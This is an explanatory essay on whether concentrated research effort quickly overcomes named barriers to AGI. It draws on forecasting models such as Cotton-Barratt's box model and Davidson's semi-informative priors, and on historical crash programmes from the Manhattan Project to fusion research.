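# How quickly does focused effort overcome recognised barriers in AI research?

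## What is claimed about recognised barriers and focused effort?

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, a barrier is a specific missing capability or technical obstacle that people in the field say is holding back progress. Examples include poor long-range planning and the huge amount of data an AI system needs to learn something a child picks up from a few cases. A barrier becomes recognised once researchers have named it in print, and focused effort means deliberately directing people, money and computing at a recognised barrier. How quickly this works matters for forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can think, plan, learn and solve problems as competently as a person. A list of things AI still can't do is strong evidence that AGI is far off if barriers often last for decades, but weak evidence if they are usually overcome within a few years of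 attracting effort.

A participant in a 2025 forum debate made a strong version of the claim. The debate was about whether language models lack some way of judging their own ideas, and whether supplying one would take a decade or more. The participant argued that calendar time was the wrong measure. Leading AI companies could already raise tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, so investment over the next couple of years would rival or exceed all previous investment in the field. In this view, if researchers then identified a plausible main bottleneck to AGI, companies would hire huge numbers of people from every field that might help, including mathematics, neurobiology and philosophy. They would accept wasting most of the money because success would be worth more than the whole world economy. Existing AI tools would also make these researchers more productive.

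The transformer, the neural-network design behind most current language models, arrived in 2017, 61 years after AI began as a field in 1956. A forecaster who counts years might expect the next insight of that size to take another six decades. But the field was tiny for most of that time, so a forecaster who counts cumulative effort, meaning all the resources spent on a problem so far, might expect it much sooner at today's spending. An earlier and bolder version of the claim, from 2023, was that no known obstacle should last more than about six months once people invest effort in removing it.

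The opposing view treats the remaining barriers as basic science, which keeps no schedule. Bouchard (2025), in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, listed six of them:

- **Hierarchical planning:** handling tasks nested inside other tasks. Making a sandwich includes fetching bread, which includes walking to the kitchen, which may include stepping over the cat.
- **Continual learning:** learning lastingly from new experience after deployment.
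- **Learning from video:** a single pixel carries no meaning in the way that a word does.
- **Data efficiency:** DeepMind's AlphaStar learned the video game StarCraft II from 971,000 human games, about 18.5 years of continuous play, and then from 60,000 years of play against itself.
- **Generalisation:** DeepMind's MuZero could play 57 Atari games, but it couldn't have played a 58th without further training.
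- **Reliability:** being right nearly every time, where most systems are right most of the time.

Bouchard considered AGI very unlikely within five to ten years and thought it futile to guess whether it was 30 years away or 120. These positions are somewhat at odds, because if nobody can predict when basic science will produce the necessary advances, it is hard to be confident that it won't do so soon. Bouchard's answer is that all six problems would have to be solved, which is less likely than solving any one of them. That helps only if the problems are separate enough that one new method couldn't solve several at once.

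### How developers build and test current systems

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. In pretraining, developers feed the network an enormous amount of text and have it predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. After each error, the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve similar predictions. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Pretraining gives the model broad knowledge but doesn't fit it to any particular job.

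In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is right or the code works. Developers have used this stage to train "reasoning systems", models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Many recent gains have come from this stage and from letting models use more computing on each answer.

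When an AI system's results can be checked automatically, focused effort is easy to apply, since a company can buy more computing power and use it to give the system more practice. Without an automatic check, it is less clear how to turn money into progress. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Dario Amodei*) that he was 90% confident of having what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. Part of his remaining doubt concerned tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

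Researchers usually measure progress with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that most of them then report the score as though it were the capability itself, so a model that does well on a set of mathematics problems is credited with mathematical reasoning. The degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about the underlying ability is called construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading conferences, warns that weak links between test tasks and the abilities they stand for can lead to poorly supported claims and misdirected research. A simpler problem is contamination. If the test questions were in the training data, a high score may only show that the model memorised them.

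### Recognition, effort and cause

The strong claim treats three things as one, though they don't have to occur together: researchers recognise a barrier, someone directs effort at it, and that effort overcomes it.

People agree less about what the barriers are than the claim suggests. In reply to the six-month version, one machine-learning researcher offered to bet that ten authors from the main conferences would name more than ten well-defined obstacles, with only partial overlap. A company can't focus its hiring on the main bottleneck until it has decided what that is. People also disagree about whether a missing ability is a barrier at all. Patel doubts that AI will change the world much until it can learn on the job, as his video editors do over many months. Amodei thinks that companies can get most of the way to that change without on-the-job learning.

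The money that AI companies raise is mostly not aimed at any named barrier. The participant in the 2025 debate granted that much of the next wave would go into physical infrastructure. Waste is also more harmful than the argument assumes. Amodei told Patel that if he committed to a trillion dollars a year of computing for late 2027 and revenue then came in at 800 billion, Anthropic would go bankrupt. Fortune (2026) summarised his reasoning as meaning that even a slight miscalculation could sink the company. Even if the eventual prize is larger than the world economy, companies have to pay bills that fall due before anyone has won it. This counts only partly against the strong claim, because a research team costs far less than a data centre and a company could afford plenty of failed ones. But someone still has to choose the projects, and the researcher who offered the bet thought the field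 chose badly. In his or her view, machine learning strongly favours certain kinds of problem, so it can produce many impressive papers while making little progress on the real bottlenecks.

Cause is the hardest of the three to establish, and the optimists disagree about it. Since 2017 Amodei has held what he calls the "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis, that clever new techniques don't matter very much. On this view, progress depends mainly on the amount of computing, the quantity, quality and breadth of the data, the length of training and an objective that keeps working at any scale, plus two conditions to do with numerical stability. If he is right, barriers will fall quickly, and the specialists whom companies hired to attack them will deserve little of the credit. His forecast resembles that of the strong claim, but his explanation is different. The two explanations predict different outcomes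 for barriers that nobody has targeted. Amodei's implies that these should shrink anyway as training grows larger and broader, while the hiring argument gives no reason to expect progress until somebody works on them.

### What counts as solved

People who argue about whether a barrier has been overcome often use different standards. The easiest to apply is a high test score, because it is public and dated, and other researchers can check it.

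A stricter standard is reliable use in the world. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the example of his Tesla in 2023, which looked as if it could do everything but was still far from dependable. If a job has ten steps and no chance to correct mistakes, a system that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the whole job correctly about 35% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds about 90% of the time. The *International AI Safety Report* calls the distance between test results and practical value the "evaluation gap". The best systems it covered, from 2025, could complete software tasks that take people just over two hours at a 50% success rate, but only 25-minute tasks at 80%. Later systems handle longer tasks, but the length still depends on the success rate required. The report also describes a study in which experienced programmers believed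 AI was making them faster when it slowed them down by 19% on complex work.

Under the strictest standard, overcoming a barrier requires a general mechanism, an ability that carries over to cases nobody prepared the system for. Patel put a version of this to Amodei, paraphrasing the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton. He said that a system with the true core of human learning wouldn't need purpose-built practice environments to learn Excel, PowerPoint and web browsing, so companies' building them suggests that something basic is missing. Amodei replied that the environments are meant to provide enough variety for the model to generalise, as broad text did for earlier models, rather than to cover every skill. He and Sutton could therefore agree that a model uses Excel well and still disagree about whether the barrier has been overcome.

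Bouchard wrote that language models had made "no progress" on any of the six problems, and two readers disputed this. Ben West proposed a bet in which strangers in a coffee shop would judge whether a video model from 2025 produced more realistic clips than one from 2023. Toby Crisford pointed out that OpenAI's o3 had matched human performance on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that test whether a system can infer a rule from a few examples. Both counted better results as progress, whereas Bouchard wanted progress on the underlying research problems and had already dismissed question-and-answer benchmarks as a way to track it. That position is coherent, but Bouchard also held that nobody can readily quantify such progress, which makes a claim of "no progress" very hard to refute.

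### What can happen to a barrier

Focused work can overcome a recognised barrier. Multi-step mathematics is a fair example, at least judged by test scores. Developers trained models to reason in explicit steps, using problems with checkable answers, and in July 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result.

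A general method can also bypass a barrier by making it irrelevant. Early language models learned from narrow collections of text and did poorly on other kinds. As Amodei tells it, GPT-1 trained largely on fiction and generalised badly, and this improved when OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a broad scrape of web pages. Given a list of house sizes and prices, GPT-2 could continue the pattern, performing a rough linear regression that nobody had taught it.

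After a barrier is overcome, a harder version sometimes replaces it. In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would soon write 90% of lines of code, and he says this came true at Anthropic and some of its customers. He now calls that "a very weak criterion". The harder version is doing all of a software engineer's work, including setting up computing environments, testing features and writing memos.

Some barriers remain. Pretraining uses trillions of tokens, far more than the number of words any human hears or reads. Amodei concedes that this difference in sample efficiency, meaning how much a system learns from a given amount of experience, is a puzzle. He also guesses that it doesn't matter, in effect predicting that AI research will bypass this barrier.

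### What would count as evidence

The strong claim would gain support if researchers had listed barriers in advance and most of them had then been overcome, by a standard fixed beforehand, within a few years of the start of serious effort. It would gain more if heavily funded barriers had been overcome sooner than neglected ones that seemed about as hard, and if the solutions had come from work aimed at those barriers. Bypassing a barrier supports the forecast that recognised barriers don't last, but it is little evidence that focused effort is the reason.

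The claim would be weaker if barriers survived many years of well-funded, direct work, if test scores rose sharply while the same weakness kept appearing in ordinary use, or if barriers fell at much the same rate whether or not anybody targeted them. Famous successes alone can't show whether the claim is true, because people remember solved problems and forget abandoned ones.

Both sides can also explain away contrary evidence. A defender of the claim can say of any surviving barrier that nobody has tried hard enough yet, and a sceptic can say of any barrier overcome that it was never the real problem. To prevent this, someone has to specify how much effort counts as serious and when it is taken to have started, and the sceptic has to say beforehand what would count as a solution. The six-month version is the easiest to test, since one barrier that outlasts a year of well-funded work would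 refute it. "Most barriers, within a few years" is more plausible but harder to check, because it requires a full count of barriers, including those that were not overcome.

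## How long should a problem of unknown difficulty take?

To say that a barrier fell quickly, a forecaster needs some idea of how long overcoming it should have taken. Estimating this is easy for a task made of familiar steps. Someone planning to give every child a laptop can estimate the cost fairly well, because delivering the next laptop is much like delivering the last. Estimating is harder for problems like building an economical fusion reactor or getting an AI system to keep learning after deployment. People have to solve such a problem only once, nothing in the past resembles it closely, and even experts may not know its cost to within a factor of ten.

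Several simple models estimate the probability of solving a problem whose difficulty is unknown. They can show how the expected wait depends on the effort already spent, how fast that effort is growing and how long researchers have been failing, but not how hard a particular barrier is.

### Giving every factor of ten an equal chance

Owen Cotton-Barratt set out the simplest of these models in 2014, in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. Suppose a problem has a difficulty D, measured in researcher-years (one researcher-year is one person's work for a year). Researchers solve the problem once their total effort reaches D, and gain nothing before then. The forecaster doesn't know D but thinks it lies between a low value x and a high value y.

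Cotton-Barratt expressed this ignorance by giving each factor of ten between x and y the same chance of containing D. If x is 10 researcher-years and y is 100,000, there is a 25% chance that D lies between 10 and 100, and the same for 100 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000, and 10,000 to 100,000. He called this the box model because a graph of these beliefs on a logarithmic scale is a flat-topped box. The more obvious choice, treating every number between x and y as equally likely, would put 90% of the probability above 10,000, which amounts to a confident claim that the problem is very hard.

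The chance of success by effort z is the fraction of the box to the left of z. On the logarithmic scale the whole box has width ln(y/x), where ln is the natural logarithm, and the part up to z has width ln(z/x). So:

chance of success by effort z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Doubling z always adds ln 2 to the numerator, so going from 20 researcher-years to 40 adds as much as going from 20,000 to 40,000. Each extra researcher-year adds less than the one before, roughly in inverse proportion to the effort already spent.

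If researchers have spent z without success, the forecaster has learned that D is greater than z. She discards the part of the box to the left of z and scales up the rest so that it again adds to 100%. The chance of success by some larger effort z′ becomes:

ln(z′/z) / ln(y/z)

Suppose that researchers have put 1,000 researcher-years into a barrier without overcoming it, and that the upper bound is 100,000. Raising the total tenfold, to 10,000, gives a chance of ln 10 / ln 100, or 50%, of overcoming it, and the lower bound no longer affects this figure.

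The upper bound is mostly a guess, but an error in it has a limited effect on the answer. If the bound were a million instead of 100,000, the chance of success from a tenfold increase would be 33% instead of 50%. Cotton-Barratt argued in a follow-up essay that the guess will rarely change the answer by more than a factor of ten or so, because the formula uses its logarithm.

### From effort to years

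To turn effort into waiting time, the forecaster also needs to know how fast effort is growing. Here is the same barrier, with 1,000 researcher-years spent and an upper bound of 100,000, under different assumptions about growth.

| Growth of cumulative effort | Chance added in the first year | Years to a 50% chance | Years to the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 15 points | 3.3 | 6.6 |
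| Grows 50% a year | 9 points | 5.7 | 11.4 |
| A constant team of 100 people | 2 points | 90 | 990 |

In the top two rows, each year adds the same number of percentage points until effort reaches the upper bound. With a constant team, each year adds less than the one before. The problem's difficulty is equally uncertain in every row, but the wait for an even chance of solving it ranges from about three to 90 years.

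This is the best theoretical argument for counting effort instead of years, and it applies most strongly to barriers that researchers have only recently started to work on. A thousand recruits can double the cumulative effort on this barrier in a year. If the field had already spent 100,000 researcher-years, doubling that in a year would take 100,000 recruits. A field cannot keep doubling its cumulative effort every year for long, because it soon runs out of people to hire. The table also leaves out the parallelisation penalty, the loss when many researchers work at once, so it counts a thousand people working for one year as equal to ten people working for a century.

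### Allowing for a very long wait

A forecaster who uses the box is certain that 100,000 researcher-years, its upper bound, will be enough. As effort approaches that figure, each failure makes her more hopeful about the next year because less of the box is left. If effort doubles each year, she gives the first year a 15% chance of success and, after five failed years, gives the sixth a 61% chance. That makes sense only if she has a good reason to trust the upper bound, such as a slow method that is sure to work with that much effort.

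A Pareto distribution has no upper limit. It starts from complete ignorance about the scale of the difficulty and then takes account of the effort that has already failed. After z researcher-years without success, the chance of success by z′ is:

1 − (z/z′)^a

Here a is a positive number, and a small value leaves a large chance that the problem is extremely hard. The Global Priorities Project essay notes that Fallenstein and Mennen had proposed this distribution for the difficulty of building a general-purpose AI.

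With a set at 0.3, a tenfold increase in effort again has a 50% chance of success, and a doubling has a 19% chance, close to the 15% from the box. The two models differ more for larger increases. A hundredfold increase is certain to succeed in the box but has only a 75% chance under the Pareto distribution. Under the Pareto distribution, each further tenfold increase also has a 50% chance if the earlier ones have failed.

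This model is weak because its answer is sensitive to a, and people have little intuition about a's value. They can at least argue about whether 100,000 researcher-years would be enough. If a is 1, doubling the effort gives a 50% chance of success and a tenfold increase gives 90%. The essay suggests estimating a from a broad range of solved problems, but these are a biased sample.

### Updating on a run of failures

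A different approach treats research as a series of trials, each of which might succeed. The traditional starting point is Laplace's rule of succession, under which the chance of success after n straight failures is 1/(n + 2). If each year of AI research is a trial, the people who founded the field in 1956 should have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, rejected this, since ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. He replaced it with a more flexible rule:

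expected chance of success on the next trial = 1 / (N + n/v)

The forecaster chooses N and v. She gives the first trial a 1/N chance of success, and v controls how much she learns from failure. The rule treats her as if she had already seen v successes in N × v trials before the research began, a success rate of 1/N. Davidson calls these "virtual successes". After n real failures, the success rate is v/(N × v + n), and dividing the top and bottom by v gives the rule.

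Suppose N is 100. With v at 1, the expected chance of success falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 150 after 50 failures, and to 1 in 200 after 100. With v at 0.1, it falls to 1 in 600 after 50 failures, which Davidson thought far too drastic, because 50 failures aren't very surprising when each trial had only a 1% chance. With v at 10, it falls only to 1 in 110 after 100 failures. He preferred values of v between 0.5 and 1. When v is 1, there is an even chance of success within the first N − 1 trials, which makes N easy to interpret.

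For AGI, Davidson's central choice was an N of 300, counting in years from 1956. The 64 failures up to 2020 lowered the expected annual chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, which implied about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Epoch AI's summary of his work, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), gives 4% as his chance for the first trial, which would mean an even chance of AGI within 24 years of starting. The 4% appears to be his result for 2036, mistaken for his input.

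Six decades of failure therefore reduced the annual chance of success by less than a fifth. This counts against the common argument that success can't be near because people have been trying for so long. Under Davidson's rule, a long run of failures should greatly lower someone's estimate only if they expected early success. Anyone very pessimistic about the next few years must have thought from the beginning that the problem would probably take centuries.

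Davidson also brought effort into the rule by redefining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far, so a year of faster growth contains more trials. From the growth in published papers, he estimated that AI research was growing at 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole. That raised his central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%. In this version, each of the first doublings of total AI research has about a 6% chance of producing AGI, less than half the 15% in the box example. The two figures differ because they rest on different assumptions about difficulty, and the formulas aren't enough to determine which assumption is right for a given barrier.

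### What past problems suggest

The most important choice in Davidson's rule is N, which he based on reference classes, sets of past cases similar enough to give a base rate for a new one. He considered the most relevant class to be ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field had tried to build. He listed 11, which had taken a median of 75 years. On an optimistic reading, AGI had a 50% chance of being achieved within 50 years of sustained work, and on a conservative one, it had a 25% chance within a century.

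Davidson's other reference classes mostly served as checks. Technologies that transform work and society are rare, and assuming there had been two so far, he put the initial annual chance of AGI below 1 in 130. He also applied the same reasoning to every major technology that scientists were trying to build in 2020, and found that an initial annual chance above about 1 in 100 would imply an implausible number of breakthroughs. Notable mathematical conjectures suggested about 1 in 170, though he doubted that they had much in common with AGI. He called all these arguments "fairly weak".

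Every project on the list of 11 technologies succeeded, which is an obvious problem that Davidson acknowledged. If for each success there was an equally ambitious project that never worked, half of the 22 projects would have failed, and the median wait would be at least as long as the slowest success on the list. Davidson tried to allow for this in his conservative estimate, but nobody can make the correction accurately without a list of the failures.

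There is also a bias in the other direction, because a problem that researchers solve in three years is seldom remembered as a great ambition. A list of historic achievements will therefore contain few easy problems, while a list of AI barriers that researchers named in advance could contain many. This makes the median of 75 years a poor estimate of how long an AI barrier will last, and it could be too high or too low.

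Mathematical conjectures are better evidence in one respect, because people write down the unsolved ones too. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal describes how the research group AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when each was posed and resolved, and updated the list in 2020. The group used a Kaplan–Meier estimator, a statistical method that counts an open conjecture as having survived to its present age instead of leaving it out. The results fitted an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years. This means a conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved each year, or 6% per decade, however long it has been open.

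Bergal lists several reasons the data may be misleading. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone eventually solved it, and very recent solutions are also easy to remember. Both effects would make the wait look shorter than it is. Conjectures may also become famous because they are hard, which would make the wait look longer. The last hundred years of the curve, which cover the oldest conjectures, are based on very few cases.

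The half-life of 117 years measures time rather than effort, and under the Pareto model it could be much shorter if effort grew faster. If difficulty follows a Pareto distribution and cumulative effort grows at a steady rate, waiting times follow an exponential curve, as they do for the conjectures. Suppose, purely for illustration, that cumulative effort on a typical conjecture grows by 2% a year. A half-life of 117 years then corresponds to a value of 0.3 for a. If mathematicians instead doubled their cumulative effort every year, problems of equal difficulty would have a half-life of 3.3 years, or about eight years if the starting assumption were 5% growth. Century-long waits are therefore compatible with quick results from concentrated effort, but they aren't evidence for it, because the data contain no measure of effort.

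### A bad approach or a hard problem?

These models all treat every researcher-year as the same, however it was spent. But when an attempt fails, the approach may have been wrong, or it may have been right and needed more time. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) studies how someone should search when they can't tell which.

In Wu's model, a solver divides a fixed flow of effort among different approaches and can give up some payoff to think of a new one. Each approach has the same independent chance of being valid, and a flawed approach never works. Working on a valid approach produces a breakthrough at a random time, sooner on average for an easy problem than a hard one. The solver sees only whether a breakthrough has happened.

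If the solver knows how hard the problem is, the best policy is to work on an approach for a fixed time, then drop it for good and think of another. When the difficulty is unknown, the best policy is to keep returning to abandoned approaches. The solver works on approach A for a while, then gives B the same amount of effort. If both fail, the solver works on the two together before looking for a third. Each new approach gets exclusive attention until it has had as much work as the older ones. Each time, the solver also puts more work into the existing approaches before looking for another.

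One of Wu's examples shows why. Each approach has a 75% chance of being valid, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and an easy problem produces breakthroughs at twice the rate of a hard one. The solver spends 1.06 units of time on A without success. By Bayes' rule, this lowers the chance that A is valid from 75% to 41% and the chance that the problem is easy from 50% to 40%. The solver then spends 1.06 units on B. When that fails too, the chance that the problem is easy drops to 31%, but the chance that A is valid rises slightly, to 43%, because B's failure makes the problem look harder, and A's failure is weaker evidence against A if the problem is hard. A new approach also looks less promising than before, so the solver now does better to return to A than to pay for another idea.

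Cumulative effort is harder to interpret when everyone works on the same approach. If that approach has a 75% chance of being valid, their chance of success can't exceed 75%, however many of them there are. A large total may therefore mean that researchers have tested one idea thoroughly but learned little about how hard the barrier is. Similarly, a barrier that one popular method has failed to overcome for ten years may be much easier than one that a dozen different methods have failed to overcome in the same period.

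Wu also found that the solver should never stop looking for new approaches if even hard problems are solvable. After enough failed work on the existing approaches, the solver concludes that they were all flawed. Failure on a flawed approach isn't evidence of difficulty, so the solver's estimate of how hard the problem is moves back towards its optimistic starting point. If hard problems are impossible, the solver eventually stops looking. The model assumes an ideal searcher whose approaches are independent and equally promising, whereas real researchers follow fashions. It doesn't estimate how long any actual barrier should take.

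### Where the assumptions break down

The box and Pareto models assume that a solution exists. If it might not, the forecaster should multiply the model's chance of success by the chance that the problem is solvable, and lower the second number as failures accumulate. For example, if a forecaster using the earlier box of 10 to 100,000 researcher-years initially thought the problem 80% likely to be solvable, that figure would fall to 67% after 1,000 researcher-years of failure. A tenfold increase in effort would then have a 33% chance of success instead of 50%.

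The faster someone expected a barrier to fall, the more repeated failure should raise their estimate of the chance that it's impossible to overcome. Davidson tried giving AGI an initial 20% chance of being impossible. For someone who had expected a 1 in 300 chance of success each year, the failures up to 2020 raised this only to 23%. For someone who had expected 1 in 10, they raised it to 67%. Outright impossibility is less of a concern for abilities that people already have, because the human brain is a physical system that has them. But engineers may still be unable to reproduce those abilities on the computers they have, at a price they can pay.

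The models also assume that a problem has no partial solutions. In another essay, Cotton-Barratt considered a field containing many separate problems of different difficulty. In one of his examples, researchers work in parallel on 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last. They have solved 16 after 200 units of effort, 58 after 1,000 and 81 after 2,000. If an AI barrier is a collection of problems like this, it will fall gradually rather than in a particular year. Reliability may be an example, since a system can become dependable at one kind of task after another.

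A solution may also need several parts and be useless until all of them exist. If one part contains nearly all the difficulty, finishing the others quickly is little evidence of how much work remains. Davidson built versions of his model in which AGI required several achievements, in any order or in a fixed sequence. In these versions, the chance of success was very low in the early years and rose later. With the total chance over the first century held fixed, they came within a factor of two of his simpler model after roughly 35 to 50 years. That was good enough for a forecast about AGI, which researchers had been pursuing since 1956. It is of little help in predicting whether a newly recognised barrier will fall within three years, because the models disagree most in the early years.

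Finally, the formulas assume the forecaster knows only that nobody has succeeded yet, but she usually knows more. They give another hundred dollars a small chance of solving fusion this afternoon, which nobody expects. Cotton-Barratt's more extreme example was travel to other stars, where people are so far from success that they haven't reached the left-hand edge of the box. Davidson made a similar correction, lowering his central estimate for AGI by 2036 from 8% to 4.6% if someone in 2021 could already rule out AGI before 2025. Visible progress can also shorten the expected wait. When researchers can measure their progress and its speed, as with the number of transistors on a chip, Davidson recommends extrapolating from those measurements instead of using his rule.

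### Does research have a first trial?

Some critics think Davidson's framework fails at a more basic level because research, unlike rolling a die, has no clear first trial. The early attempts at an invention usually have no chance of complete success, because the materials, tools or theory don't exist yet. Thousands of inventors in ancient Greece could have worked for centuries without producing an electric light bulb. Once the prerequisites exist, success can become almost inevitable. On this view, the chance of success isn't constant from year to year, and asking what it is in year one is meaningless.

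Defenders of the trial model point to the later history of the light bulb. Thomas Edison tested thousands of materials for the filament, and each test was something like a lottery ticket. The critics answer that other inventors had been making incandescent bulbs for decades before Edison, so his search covered only the last part of a much longer effort.

Davidson replies that the forecaster doesn't need to believe the trials are real. She can choose N by asking how likely success was within the first 50 or 100 years, a question that makes sense even if no particular year was the first trial. Dividing the same period into months instead of years then makes almost no difference, because each month gets a smaller chance. She can also start counting later, once success has become possible, or use a version of the model that requires several steps. He argues that the forecast depends on how probability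 is spread over total effort, and that other reasonable ways of producing that spread would give similar results.

This deals with the complaint about the words "first trial", but only partly with the complaint about prerequisites. Edison's search suggests that a steady chance per unit of effort is a fair description once the necessary pieces exist and people are trying combinations of them. Before then, extra effort aimed directly at the goal may achieve almost nothing, and the money would do more good spent on whatever is missing. A forecaster applying any of these models to an AI barrier first has to judge which situation researchers are in, and misjudging this can matter far more than the choice between a box and a Pareto curve.

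## What did crash programmes outside AI achieve?

A crash programme is a time-limited project that spends heavily to reach one technical goal quickly. The best-known ones produced the atomic bomb, the Moon landings and the first Covid-19 vaccines. Governments and scientists have also promised a cure for cancer, power from controlled nuclear fusion and a vaccine against HIV, and failed to deliver them on time. Comparing these cases can show whether the successful programmes had something the others lacked, such as existing knowledge, more money, several approaches at once or a quick way to test the result. The comparison can't give a success rate, because it covers only six famous cases.

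### Three programmes that succeeded

Physicists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938. The American government began funding research on it in 1940, at first with only a few hundred thousand dollars. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes how the Office of Scientific Research and Development, a new wartime agency, ran this early work. In December 1942 its researchers in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction, though their reactor would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for a bomb. The Army took over the research in May 1943 as part of the Manhattan Project and tested a bomb in July 1945.

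The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion, or about $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The original estimate was $148 million. Most of the money was spent on making the bomb's fuel. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project* reports that the two main production sites accounted for about 80% of the cost, and the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the bomb, for 4%.

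President Kennedy announced in May 1961 that the United States would land a man on the Moon before the end of the decade, and Apollo 11 did so in July 1969. The programme cost $98 billion in 2008 dollars. It built on years of ballistic missile work, and the Air Force had begun developing the Moon rocket's main engine before NASA existed.

Operation Warp Speed began in May 2020 to deliver 300 million doses of a Covid-19 vaccine, with the first ready by January 2021. D’Souza, Hoyt and colleagues report in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations* that two vaccines completed clinical trials in ten months, whereas developing a vaccine usually takes ten years or more. Vaccination began in December 2020. The official budget was $18 billion, though some officials put the spending at $26 billion to $30 billion. The vaccine companies built on a decade of publicly funded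 research into coronaviruses, ways of stabilising their proteins and ways of delivering messenger RNA (mRNA), which gives cells instructions for making a protein. Manufacturing went less well. Pfizer and Moderna had contracts for 400 million doses by March 2021, but the US population had received only 63 million by the end of January.

### Three problems that outlasted the forecasts

On 23 April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced that scientists had found the virus that causes AIDS. Accounts differ on the vaccine forecast that followed. Scientific American's *25 Years Later* quotes her as hoping to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. A *New England Journal of Medicine* article reposted by Bizcommunity reports that a senior official in her department predicted a marketable vaccine in two or three years. A French researcher, Daniel Zagury, did begin a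 field trial in Zaire in 1986, according to The Gay & Lesbian Review. The forecast about testing therefore came true, but there is still no usable vaccine four decades later.

Hindustan Times' *Train the cell, then deploy* lists the main trials since then. Merck's trial stopped in 2007 after monitors found signs that the vaccine was raising the risk of infection in some men. In 2009, a trial in Thailand reported a 31% reduction in infections, too small for a marketable vaccine. A redesigned version later had no effect in South Africa. Researchers stopped two more trials in 2021 and 2023.

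In 2026 several groups used vaccines to make monkeys produce broadly neutralising antibodies, which block many strains of HIV, according to AGI's *Un vaccino contro l’ Hiv, la ricerca sta accelerando* (2026). In one of these studies, fewer than half the monkeys responded, and only one reached a protective level of the antibodies. Trials in people have produced only precursors of such antibodies. De Miguel notes in *Developing an HIV vaccine, one small step at a time* that no HIV vaccine has yet protected people in a large trial.

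President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971, authorising about $1.6 billion over three years. Campaigners had called for a cure by 1976, the country's 200th anniversary. Cancer still kills around 600,000 Americans a year. The age-adjusted death rate kept rising until 1991 and has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke. Doctors can now cure most cases of testicular cancer and childhood leukaemia. Cancer research therefore resembles Cotton-Barratt's field of many separate problems, some of which researchers have solved.

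Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, and by 2026 nobody had built a power station that uses it. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that scientists would learn to control fusion within two decades. An American law of 1980 set the goal of a demonstration power plant by the end of the century. In December 2022 a Californian laboratory obtained 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules of electricity. ITER, an international reactor under construction in France, was once due to start operating in 2016, but its managers now plan to begin research in 2034.

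### How much difference did money make?

The Congressional Research Service compared the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme with the energy research that the US government funded after the 1973 oil crisis. Policymakers generally consider the energy research less successful. All costs are in 2008 dollars.

| Programme | Total cost | Average per year | Peak share of federal spending | Peak share of GDP |
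|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | $22 billion | $4 billion | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | $98 billion | $7 billion | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Energy research, 1975–80 | $40 billion | $7 billion | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Energy research, 1974–2008 | $118 billion | $3 billion | 0.5% | 0.1% |

In its best-funded years, energy research received about as much a year as Apollo, and over 35 years it received almost as much as Apollo and Manhattan combined. But its peak funding was only a quarter as high as a share of the economy. Its goal was also vaguer. Manhattan had to produce a bomb and Apollo had to land people on the Moon, with the government as the only customer. Energy researchers were looking for sources that were clean, reliable and cheap enough for private companies to buy, and these aims sometimes conflicted.

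A clear goal and a large budget don't always make a crash programme succeed. The Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a space-based defence against missiles, ended in 1993 without producing one that worked. D'Souza and colleagues put its cost at $63 billion in 2023 dollars, compared with $37 billion for the Manhattan Project and $21 billion for Operation Warp Speed.

Fusion's supporters can reasonably say that nobody has tried a crash programme. In 1976 American officials published a plan with several levels of funding. They expected the highest level to produce a demonstration reactor by about 1990 and the lowest never to produce one. Actual funding later fell below the lowest level. Fusion is therefore poor evidence that concentrated effort fails. It also isn't evidence that such effort would have worked, because the officials who estimated the dates wanted a larger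 budget, and nobody has tested their estimates.

### Several approaches at once

In May 1942 the American fission programme had five ways of making fuel for a bomb, and nobody knew which would work on a large scale. Its leaders proposed building pilot plants for all five. By 1943 they had dropped two and gone ahead with the other three. Operation Warp Speed likewise backed six vaccines based on three technologies, and paid for factories before any vaccine was approved. Four of the six were eventually approved in the United States.

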